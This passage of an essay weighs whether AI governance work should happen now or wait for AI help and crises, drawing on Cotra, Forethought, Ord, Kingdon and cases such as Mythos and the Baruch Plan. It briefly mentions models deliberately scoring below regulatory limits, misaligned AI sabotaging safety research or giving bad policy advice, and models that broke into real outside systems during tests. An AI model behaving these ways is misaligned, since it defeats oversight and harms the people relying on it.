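A more ambitious design is to pass a strict rule now that takes effect only when AI reaches some level of ability. Leicht doubts this would work. If the condition is vague, companies won't know when the rule applies to them. If it is precise, they may be able to make a model score below the limit on purpose. Legislators would also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

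Analysts can look for policies that would help in several possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* identifies twenty options for Europe that each do well in all five of its scenarios. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the same think tank, warns that time is running out but also that the AI Act may have been premature. It recommends technical expertise in government and faster ways to revise rules. General influence is useful in the same way, because someone persuaded by Ord's advice to train students or rise through a ministry doesn't need to know yet which law she will later support.

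Modest measures can be awkward to campaign for. Leicht points out that it sounds odd to call AI the most dangerous technology ever and then ask only for transparency. A legislator who takes the danger seriously will want a proportionate solution, which incident reports don't provide. If nobody works on stricter rules while the evidence comes in, she may have to choose between badly drafted rules and no rules.

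## The case that later work counts for more

People who wait may get more help as well as better information. If AI systems become good at strategy, a question that could take an analyst most of 2027 would take AI an afternoon in 2030. A crisis could also make later work count for more by drawing sudden public attention, but AI labour could do so even if nothing goes wrong. This seriously challenges premise 5 of the case for working now, that later work won't outdo present work.

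### Crunch time

In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 20 October 2025, Ajeya Cotra described how people might use this labour. She was then an adviser at Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, where she had led grantmaking for technical AI safety research. She now works at METR.

In Cotra's account, crunch time begins when AI has taken over all or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company. Progress that people had expected to take 10 to 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. She thinks that, by default, about 12 months might pass between that point and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world. For part of that year, AI would be extremely useful but not yet very dangerous. Cotra wants people to use this time to move AI labour from building better AI to protection. AI systems could find flaws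 in power grid software before attackers do, work on defences against new diseases, or look for an agreement that would suit both the US and China.

She thinks twelve months isn't enough for all this. If there were clear signs that crunch time was starting, she would want the world to spend 10 or 20 years on the same transition. She also thinks slowing down is a matter of degree. If nearly all AI labour would otherwise go into making better AI, people could cut that share to a half or a tenth and use the rest for protection.

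Cotra thinks people should use AI for protective work as soon as it can help, whether or not crunch time has begun. She expects the help to be most valuable during crunch time, partly because so little time will be left and partly because AI systems that are good at AI research can improve AI's weaker skills. If no existing system were much use for moral philosophy or biodefence, people could direct the automated researchers to build one that was.

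This would change what funders pay for. At the time, more than 80% of the foundation's grant money went to salaries, and Cotra said that within a few years most of it might go to computing instead. The foundation might hold billions of dollars in reserve for crunch time. But it would struggle to spend the money quickly, because a junior employee usually proposes each grant and has to persuade two to four layers of managers. Donors might also hesitate for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra's advice for the meantime was to keep testing whether AI can do the grantees' work, and to track how much of the budget goes to AI.

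### What saved money would buy

A budget that buys 100 times as much work isn't necessarily worth 100 times as much, because other people's budgets will buy more too. Suppose that $1 million pays for five researcher-years today, on a problem that has had 500 researcher-years of work. The money adds 1% to the total. During crunch time, the same $1 million might buy AI labour worth 500 researcher-years. If the total has also grown 100-fold, to 50,000, the money again adds 1%. With the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's models, it would then do exactly as much good as it does today. But if the total has grown only tenfold, to 5,000, the money adds 10% and does nearly ten times as much good. (The figures are invented.)

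So a foundation gains most by saving if other people neglect to use AI for this work, which Cotra thinks may well happen. The leading companies all plan to use AI to make later AI safe, but she suspects competition will stop them from diverting much labour to it. A company whose AI systems could do the work of 100,000 very capable people might assign only the equivalent of 100 to safety. Wiblin notes that none of the companies has committed to a particular share.

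The plan also depends on crunch time lasting long enough. Cotra wants it to last at least six months, with enough warning for people to notice that it has started. If AI went from somewhat useful to vastly superhuman in a few weeks, money saved for crunch time would be almost worthless.

The order in which AI gains its abilities matters too. An AI system might be very good at making the next system learn from fewer examples but poor at everything else. People would then know that they had perhaps a year left, but they would have no AI advisers worth consulting. AI might also learn to design dangerous viruses before it could work out how to stop them. If AI systems had goals that conflicted with ours, they would have reason not only to sabotage safety research but also to give bad policy advice, since a confused government is easier to overpower.

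When she gave the interview, Cotra expected that by the early 2030s AI would surpass top human experts at all work done from a computer. The latest forecast by Lifland and colleagues puts a similar milestone in 2027. If they are right, a foundation saving for crunch time has months to prepare, and its investments will have little time to grow.

### Urgent tasks and valuable ones

Urgency is how soon someone has to do a task for it to be of any use. An urgent task is not necessarily a high-leverage one, though people often treat it as if it were.

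Suppose a House committee asks for comments on the FRONTIER Act by 15 January. The task is urgent, because a late comment is useless. But 200 companies, law firms and campaign groups are already writing comments that will together make nearly every argument worth making, so one more will probably change nothing. Suppose also that nobody has worked out what a state governor should do on the day a company announces that AI is doing almost all its research. That task has no deadline, and the first good memo on it could matter a great deal, but an analyst who always starts with the nearest deadline would write the comment instead.

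Urgency is a reason not to postpone a task, but it isn't a sufficient reason to do it. Crowding can also reduce the value of an analyst's hour whether it is spent now or later, because other people may do the same work this winter, or AI systems may do it in five years.

### Questions that can wait

Forethought based an approach to AI strategy on this second kind of crowding in *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026). *Punting* means leaving a question to later people and AI systems who will be better placed to answer it. Forethought argues that AI strategy has more open questions than people have time to study, but that at some point AI will provide far more capacity for this work and more people will take an interest. Research done today could then prove to be worth a hundredth of what it seems to be, or less, unless it helps somebody before that point or makes the later AI help better.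 So researchers should concentrate on decisions that people will have to make before the help arrives.

Forethought defines an early period that ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce something. Forethought roughly guesses that this will happen in five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15 years.

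The piece then sorts questions by whether anyone needs the answers within that period:

| Area | Worth studying now | Better left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | A legal system for living alongside superintelligent AI |
| AI safety | Whether AI might seek power before it is superintelligent | How governments should align or deploy superintelligence |
| Power | How power might become concentrated soon, and which checks and balances will stop working | How to prevent coups that would need much stronger AI |
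| AI welfare | When AI systems might first deserve moral consideration, and which early decisions will be hard to undo | Exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves |
| Deals with AI | Whether AI that can make deals will appear before anyone needs to make them | Which goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal |
| Space | A rough idea of what might happen and useful concepts for discussing it | How to divide up galaxies |

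How to preserve checks and balances is a good example of a question that can't wait. Many of these checks depend on officials who can refuse an order, and a government that replaced those officials with obedient AI systems would lose that protection. If people wait to see which protections fail, they may no longer be able to repair them.

Forethought also wants more work on basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise good new ones, so better concepts could make a large amount of later AI labour more useful. But Forethought advises against reasoning backwards from the very distant future, because too many different things could happen before then.

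Even in the middle of crunch time, waiting another month would bring more and better AI labour, so people should continue to postpone whatever work they can. But Forethought recommends a low-effort first attempt at most questions, in case an answer is needed sooner than expected.

The argument that later work counts for more thus supports doing many things now. It weakens the case for some current work, such as designing treaties for superintelligence, much more than it weakens the case for working now at all. It also fits Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model. In that model, the case for concentrating on near-term decisions becomes ten times stronger if, because of AI, the later problem gets a hundred times as much work as the earlier one, rather than the ten times his colleagues guessed.

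One commenter argued for some exceptions. Bad norms on AI welfare might become fixed early, they said, so measures that take little effort deserve attention now even if the philosophy can wait. They added that doing some strategy yourself shows you what good strategy looks like, much as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. They also wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all, or put everything into making sure that AI does it well.

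### How much does possible redundancy matter?

In the leading comment on the piece, Toby Ord accepted the general idea but argued that uncertainty makes it much weaker. Let V be the value that a piece of work would have if nobody did anything similar later, and let p be the chance that AI does more than 100 times as much work on the same question before anyone needs the answer. In that case the original work keeps at most about a hundredth of its value. Its expected value is then

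(1 − p) × V + p × V/100.

The chance of redundancy reduces the value of the work from V to about 0.5V if p is 50%, and to about 0.11V if p is 90%.

A factor of two is often too small to change what somebody should do, because the best project on one topic may easily be worth more than twice the best project on another, particularly for a person whose skills suit one of them. Ord therefore thinks the prospect of later AI help should be one consideration in choosing a topic and shouldn't rule topics out. The consideration is quite strong if one is 90% confident that the help will come in time, but he finds it hard to be more confident than that.

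He also worked out how a whole field should divide its effort. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more year on a question is proportional to (1 − p)/w, where p is the chance of redundancy and w is the work already done on it. The best division makes this value equal for every question, so w should be proportional to 1 − p. A question with a 50% chance of redundancy should therefore get half as much work as an equally important question with no such chance, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. If a field has 160 researcher-years for one question of each kind, it should spend 100 on the question with no chance of redundancy, 50 on the next and 10 on the last. More than a third of the effort would then go to questions that AI may well answer later, which is considerably more than a quick first attempt at each.

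Work on some questions doesn't have logarithmic returns. When COVID appeared, raising a vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference to the chance of vaccinating the world, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a noticeable difference. If a strategy question needs a minimum effort before anyone can make progress, putting in 10% of the usual effort could be a waste.

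A writer at Forethought agreed with Ord's mathematics but thought it incomplete. Work on a question that AI will probably answer is useful mainly in worlds where the AI help doesn't arrive, so someone choosing such work should consider how much good it would do in those worlds. Those worlds would probably be worse than the ones with AI help, but the writer didn't know whether an hour of work would achieve more or less in them.

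This could matter as much as p itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the help never comes. If an hour's work would do three times as much good in that case, because leaders have nobody else to ask, it keeps about 30% of its value. If it would do only a third as much good, because everything is too chaotic for anyone to listen, it keeps about 3%. These figures are invented and ignore the tiny value the hour keeps if help does come. Ord agreed that this is technically the right approach. He found it fairly easy to apply while working on a project, since a researcher can assume that no AI advice will arrive, but harder when choosing between projects.

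They also agreed that people might do a lot of good by making AI help more likely to arrive in time. Building tools for AI-assisted strategy could be more valuable than answering any particular question.

They still disagreed about how confident anyone can be that this help will arrive. The Forethought writer thought it was often easy to be more than 90% confident. Before the industrial revolution, for example, someone could reasonably have predicted that people would do a lot more thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. Ord gave several reasons the help might not arrive: people outside the AI companies may not have access to the tools, they may need the analysis early so that others have time to get used to it, and AI may become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

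The Moon comparison is convincing for questions like how to divide galaxies, since nobody can settle another galaxy without much other progress first. It is much less convincing for the question of who should control an AI company's most powerful model, because somebody may have to decide that in the first weeks of crunch time.

### How much research AI can already do

The best new evidence that AI can do research comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts also worked under the same limits on time and computing, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

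Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

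When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that progress on their small problems carries over to research at the leading companies. If it does, crunch time will come sooner, leaving less time for work that has to happen first.

The study measured one part of research, and the problems made that part unusually easy to check. A model could usually find out within ten minutes how good its latest solution was. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the efficiency of both fell by half or more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. Unlike the strongest human researchers, the models rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was just luck.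 Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so the models never had to decide which ones were worth solving.

None of the 540 classified solutions contained a newly invented component, but none of the human experts' solutions did either.

AI does much worse when it has to judge research without a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed 77% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did very well on other tests, agreed close to 50% of the time.

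The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's result could easily be off by ten percentage points. The researchers' preferences are also a doubtful standard, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. The researchers at first agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by having them discuss their disagreements and then keeping only confident judgements with a large difference in scores. AI may be bad at this kind of judgement partly because it is very hard for anyone.

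### Does this carry over to strategy?

Strategy seems much closer to judging proposals than to solving problems with a score. A researcher who trains a small language model can change one setting and train it again, but nobody can rerun 2023 with a threshold of 10^25 in Biden's executive order to see whether California would have copied it. Cotra made a similar point about training AI for this work. Someone can read a white paper and reward the AI for a plan that looks good, but finding out whether the plan works takes a year or more. AI could therefore become very good at writing strategies that sound sensible before it becomes good at strategy.

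The *TASTE* team also commented that it is unclear how far training a model to do well on one hard-to-check test would improve its results on others. They suggested that if such improvement were easy, today's models would already be much better.

AI does better at some of the separate tasks that make up strategy work:

- In forecasting, *Save 2050* (2026) reports that AI systems consistently beat the public in open tournaments and roughly match active human forecasters, but still trail the best professional teams. A good forecast costs about a dollar.
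- In policy research, *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) tested an AI-assisted method for analysing public opinion. It found many of the main themes in reports by human analysts, and it was faster. But the underlying data might not represent the public, and the AI summaries weren't always reliable, so the study recommends the method only as a supplement to ordinary research. It appeared in April, and newer models would probably do better.

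Easy access to forecasts, such as the odds that each of ten bills will pass, could help an analyst a lot. But Forethought's *Design sketches* warns that language models are inconsistent at judging how confident to be, and that past frequencies are of little help on some of the most important questions. For example, there is no useful base rate for how governments behave when a private company is about to build superintelligence. The essay *Can AI Do Strategy?* still treats it as an open question which strategic tasks language models can do well and how to measure their success.

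These gaps make Forethought's hundredfold increase harder to reach. Suppose AI could instantly do 80% of a strategy analyst's work, such as reading, summarising, forecasting and drafting, but she still had to choose the questions and check the answers herself. She would get through only five times as much work, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. For a hundredfold increase, AI would have to do 99% of her work. This may still happen within a few years, given how fast AI is improving. But AI would have to be good at the judgements that are hardest to test, so its success on research problems with clear scores isn't enough to show that a hundredfold increase is close.

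### What AI labour may not speed up

Even excellent AI advice would leave much of AI strategy work to people, and much of that work takes time. California's SB 53 came into force 23 months after Scott Wiener introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, which is almost twice as long as Cotra's default crunch time. AI could have written the drafts in minutes, but it couldn't have made the legislature meet more often or decided for Governor Newsom whether to sign. Legislators can move faster in an emergency, but they are more likely to if they already have a bill they understand and a coalition that supports it.

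Trust between governments also develops slowly. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI might work out an agreement that would benefit both the US and China, and a way to enforce it, but that officials from both countries would probably still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it. The idea has to be familiar before then, and she thinks something like a treaty to slow AI down takes years to become an option that people think of when they need one. If no one has explained it to officials by then, they may not even ask their AI systems to work on it.

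A reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* who had worked on scenario planning said that the main benefit of a planning exercise often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together, and that it's uncertain how many people read the report. An AI system that produced a better report overnight would provide little of that benefit. The same is probably true of coalitions. A union leader and a retired general who have argued over a bill for a year know how far each can compromise, which they couldn't have learned from a summary.

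Physical preparations also take time. Cotra's examples are stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. AI might design a better mask in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the factory, buy the material and deliver the masks. She doubts that early AI systems will be nearly as good at running thousands of workers and robots as at writing plans for them. Strategists can help now by persuading a government to pay for stockpiles.

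The serial depth that Ord describes could also limit some intellectual work. A hundred AI systems working in parallel may find each insight sooner, but if each insight depends on the one before, they still have to find them in order. This limit could apply to the basic concepts that Forethought wants people to study now.

The value of later work also depends on who has access to the AI. Cotra guesses that the leading companies will still be selling their best models when crunch time begins, because they are close competitors and need the revenue. After that, a company that pulls ahead might keep its best model to itself, or charge a very high price because it could use the same chips to train the next one. A foundation can protect itself against high prices by owning chips, or shares in the companies that make them. That wouldn't help if the best model weren't for sale, so the foundation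 might also need an agreement with a developer, and it would probably get better terms before crunch time than during it.

Governments could have trouble using these models even if companies will sell to them. Cotra worries that small bureaucratic obstacles will keep officials from adopting AI as quickly as the companies they regulate. Removing those obstacles is dull work, mostly changing purchasing and security rules one department at a time. But if nobody does it before crunch time, regulators may have to check the companies' AI-written safety reports by hand.

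## Whether crises reopen closed choices

A crisis could make later work worth more even if AI never becomes good at strategy. The case for working now assumes that choices about AI close and mostly stay closed (premise 2), but a shock can bring back an option that people had given up on. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule for the most powerful models on his first day back in office. Less than a year and a half later, after one model caused alarm, he invited companies to show such models to the government before releasing them.

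### Why proposals have to come first

The best-known account of such reversals is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of US federal politics. Kingdon thought a major policy change needs three things at once: officials paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal, and politicians with a motive to adopt it. He called these "streams" because each develops largely on its own. The short period when they come together is a *policy window*.

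Officials who look for a solution only after noticing a problem rarely succeed, according to Cairney (2018) in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*. Their attention moves on within weeks or months, while a major proposal can take years or decades to become acceptable. Specialists have to criticise it, revise it and get used to it, a process Kingdon called softening. Successful advocates therefore start with a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to, because once a window of opportunity opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

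A government can shorten this process by copying a proposal that has already been through it elsewhere, as New York did with California's AI law. Some windows are also predictable. Cairney cites a study of Canadian politics that found elections were their most frequent source.

On Kingdon's model, early preparation and late action are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Suppose that advocates have a 20% chance of having a good proposal ready when a window opens, and that a ready proposal has a 10% chance of being adopted. They then succeed 2% of the time. Raising the chance of having a proposal to 60% adds four percentage points. But if the advocates also have allies in the right offices when the window opens, so that a ready proposal has a 50% chance, the same preparation adds 20 points. (These figures are invented, and they take it for granted that a window opens.)

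Preparation may still not lead to change. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can use them. Politicians may also use a window to adopt something too vague to carry out. British governments, for example, enthusiastically embraced "prevention" in public services without working out what it would involve.

Kingdon's model is also hard to test. Cairney complains that most scholars apply its metaphors superficially. After any reform, one can probably find a problem, a proposal and a motive. Its claim that proposals take longer to develop than attention lasts is more specific, and matters most for deciding when to work.

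### What earlier crises left behind

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to international rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House. They argue that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. They don't want a crisis, but they think governments should prepare to use one.

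They see several barriers to agreement in normal times. The US can already regulate its own companies, so it has little reason to bind them by treaty. China can't accept outsiders inspecting its confidential models and training. Most other countries want access to AI more than they want limits on it. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while one estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including how much AI matters.

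The researchers then compare three past crises:

| Crisis | What already existed | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Stricter capital rules for banks; a new Financial Stability Board | Poorer countries had little say in the rules |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre and informal contacts between experts | Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks | Very little international governance |
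| COVID-19 | A World Health Organization with no power to enforce its advice | Governments improvised their own responses | Little lasting international machinery |

WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

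Wilkinson and colleagues think the financial crisis changed so much because it hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and existing institutions had the authority to act quickly. COVID-19 also hurt everyone, but governments argued over where it came from and whom to blame, and people stopped trusting the experts.

The three cases suggest that the type of crisis matters as much as its size, but they were chosen to illustrate different responses, so they can't show how often crises lead to good rules. An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the banking collapse. For example, if an American model disabled Chinese hospitals, the two governments might spend the next month arguing about whether it was an accident.

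The paper's main recommendation is to draft agreements in advance, in separable parts, so that leaders can adopt whichever ones fit the crisis. Its best precedent is a 2016 agreement to phase down a group of gases called HFCs. The US-led draft existed years before governments were ready to sign. The researchers also want governments to:

- agree beforehand on "red lines", or AI risks they won't accept;
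- give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and decide what would trigger it;
- develop technical means of shutting down or repairing a dangerous model;
- set up direct lines between governments, like the one between Moscow and Washington, and between technical experts;
- get companies to share what they know about their models' abilities and failures.

Much of this work is too slow to do in the first week of a crisis. The Moscow–Washington hotline is an imperfect precedent, though, because the two governments set it up only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them.

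### Treaties that have to wait

Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that there may never be a time when governments will agree to preventive international rules on AI. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The First World War had been over for four years, but the victors were still competing to build warships at great expense, and good arguments for stopping had achieved nothing. They signed only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the US had little need for more naval power.

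Leicht thinks the US and China currently have too little to gain from a treaty. Timing is also a problem, because governments will keep changing their minds about AI while they negotiate. Diplomats might spend two years on an agreement about deepfakes and jobs, only for their leaders to decide that AI is mainly a military matter and start again. The EU's AI Act nearly failed in this way. It began as a technical law on a minor subject, and when AI became politically important, national leaders had little reason to trust the compromises their officials had reached.

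He therefore expects international rules to come out of hurried summits about a specific danger, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. He advises advocates to write short proposals in the language of the officials who will handle that danger, and to keep them "in the drawer". He also advises them to explain AI to officials in countries that often help with negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar. His most useful precedent is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won support from China and Russia, but didn't last.

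Leicht and the Chatham House researchers, Wilkinson and colleagues, both want drafts ready before a crisis, but they disagree about how much governments can settle in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree on the main obligations while the pressure is low. If Leicht is right, leaders will ignore much of that agreement in a crisis, and the time would be better spent on several rough drafts for different emergencies.

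The naval treaty also shows that a closed choice can reopen without a disaster, in this case because the race had become too expensive. Something similar could happen with AI if governments grow tired of paying for it, although private companies currently pay for most of it.

### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb was about as big a shock as advocates of international control could have hoped for, and they still failed to establish it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies their attempt for lessons about AI.

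In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to begin talks with the Soviet Union before an arms race started. He persuaded neither, and both came to suspect him of being a security risk. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. In November 1945 Bush proposed that countries share information in stages and that the US eventually give up its bombs. His plan became the basis of an official American proposal a month later.

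In March 1946, a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced a much more detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work, but countries could still run power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe think nobody could have drawn up this plan without a scientist, because the others involved knew almost nothing about atomic energy.

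President Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He removed the Security Council's veto on atomic matters, added swift punishment for violators, and wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium resources before the US gave up anything comparable. His appointment surprised the scientists, and they had no effective response. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the US destroy its bombs within three months. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

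The advisers thus shaped much of the draft but had almost no influence on the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials expected to keep their lead for years and saw no need to give it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the US would have seemed to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. A better drafting process would probably have made no difference, so another month of Oppenheimer's time would have done very little to bring about a treaty.

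The plan also wrongly assumed that nuclear fuel could be "denatured" so that nobody could use it in a bomb. If governments had adopted the plan in the rush after Hiroshima, they would have relied on a safeguard that didn't work.

This is a single case, and AI differs from the bomb in important ways. Private companies build most AI, and their work is harder to verify. The effort also wasn't entirely wasted, since Los Alamos National Laboratory says the plan left a legacy in nuclear safeguards. But the shock that made international control seem possible also led Stalin to speed up his bomb project and Britain to restart its own. A frightening demonstration of AI could likewise persuade governments that they need a treaty and also that they need to beat their rivals.

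### What followed Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the White House might order agencies to test new models. Later that month Trump cancelled a stricter version of the order after industry pushback, which Cybersecurity Dive reported. He signed a narrower one on 2 June.

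The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It also gives them 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary system for early access to new models.

The federal testing centre, CAISI, already had voluntary agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the order to build on CAISI's work, which began under Biden. A source told Axios that the White House had been working on a testing plan before Mythos. The people who helped build CAISI's testing capacity in 2023 may therefore have influenced the response to a model that did not yet exist.

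Opponents of regulation were ready too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, secured the shorter, 30-day access period and kept the system voluntary, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). He and another official, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) reports that some in industry had wanted only 14 days.

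So Mythos reopened a choice that had seemed closed, but only partly. Companies still don't have to give the federal government access to a new model. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they hadn't published it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. If Conner is right, the framework may bind companies more in practice than on paper, but the public can't check whether it does.

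Europe also responded by making an arrangement with the company. PPC Land (2026) reports that, the day before Trump signed his order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

### The summer's incidents and the talks with China

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things.

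It is hard to find a policy that these disclosures caused. The White House finished its framework in August, but the June order had already set the deadline. The state laws that require companies to report serious incidents also predated the disclosures. Members of Congress already had the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, and the bill was still in committee in December.

The disclosures may not have been what policy scholars call a *focusing event*. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues follow the political scientist Thomas Birkland in defining this as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. The break-ins were a sign of possible harm, but companies revealed them one by one, some time after they had happened. Petridou and colleagues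 also warn that nobody can know beforehand which events will change the political agenda, so the disclosures might still matter when the new Congress meets in January.

The talks between the US and China produced something closer to what Chatham House had recommended. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, adds that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement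 in the written statements.

These talks suggest that the option of cooperating with China is less firmly closed than Leicht's account implies, though neither leader has publicly accepted limits on training or foreign inspections. The talks also leave much for strategists to work out, including what counts as an incident, how soon each side must report it, and what it can keep secret. It isn't clear who has a usable draft of these rules. An analyst who drafts them this winter could have more influence than one who writes another general treaty on superintelligence.

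### The trouble with waiting for a crisis

A crisis can strengthen those who are already powerful. Governments needed Anthropic's cooperation to examine Mythos, and this gave the company bargaining power. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that the emergency measures had entrenched financial regulators and technocrats, and countries with no say in the rules had to live with them.

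Crises also help people whose proposals are bad or have little to do with the problem. Petridou and colleagues cite George W. Bush and Dick Cheney, who used the political climate after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to argue that Iraq was linked to al-Qaeda. The US invaded Iraq in 2003. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because its negotiators pushed experts aside when voters wanted to punish Germany. Having a good proposal ready is valuable partly because it gives leaders an alternative to a bad one.

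The most serious problem is that a crisis big enough to move governments may come when they can no longer restrain AI, for instance because a dangerous model has already spread. Suppose that preparation raises the chance of a good response from 10% to 30% if governments can still act. If there is a 50% chance that they can still act after the first serious crisis, preparation adds ten percentage points to the overall chance of a good response. If that chance is only 10%, preparation adds two points, and trying to get rules in place beforehand looks much better by comparison. Nobody knows the real chance that governments could still act, and it probably differs between a banking failure and an AI system that escapes human control.

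Mythos gives some grounds for hope. Officials responded while only a few organisations had the model, so a frightening ability can be enough to get their attention even before it does great damage. But their response went only as far as a voluntary framework, and the actual break-ins that summer don't seem to have led to much more. Governments may also get used to such news. Leicht thinks each advance in AI makes a later "wake-up call" less likely to work.

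Drafts also go out of date as AI changes, so anyone who prepares for a crisis has to spend part of every year revising the plan until the crisis comes, if it ever does.
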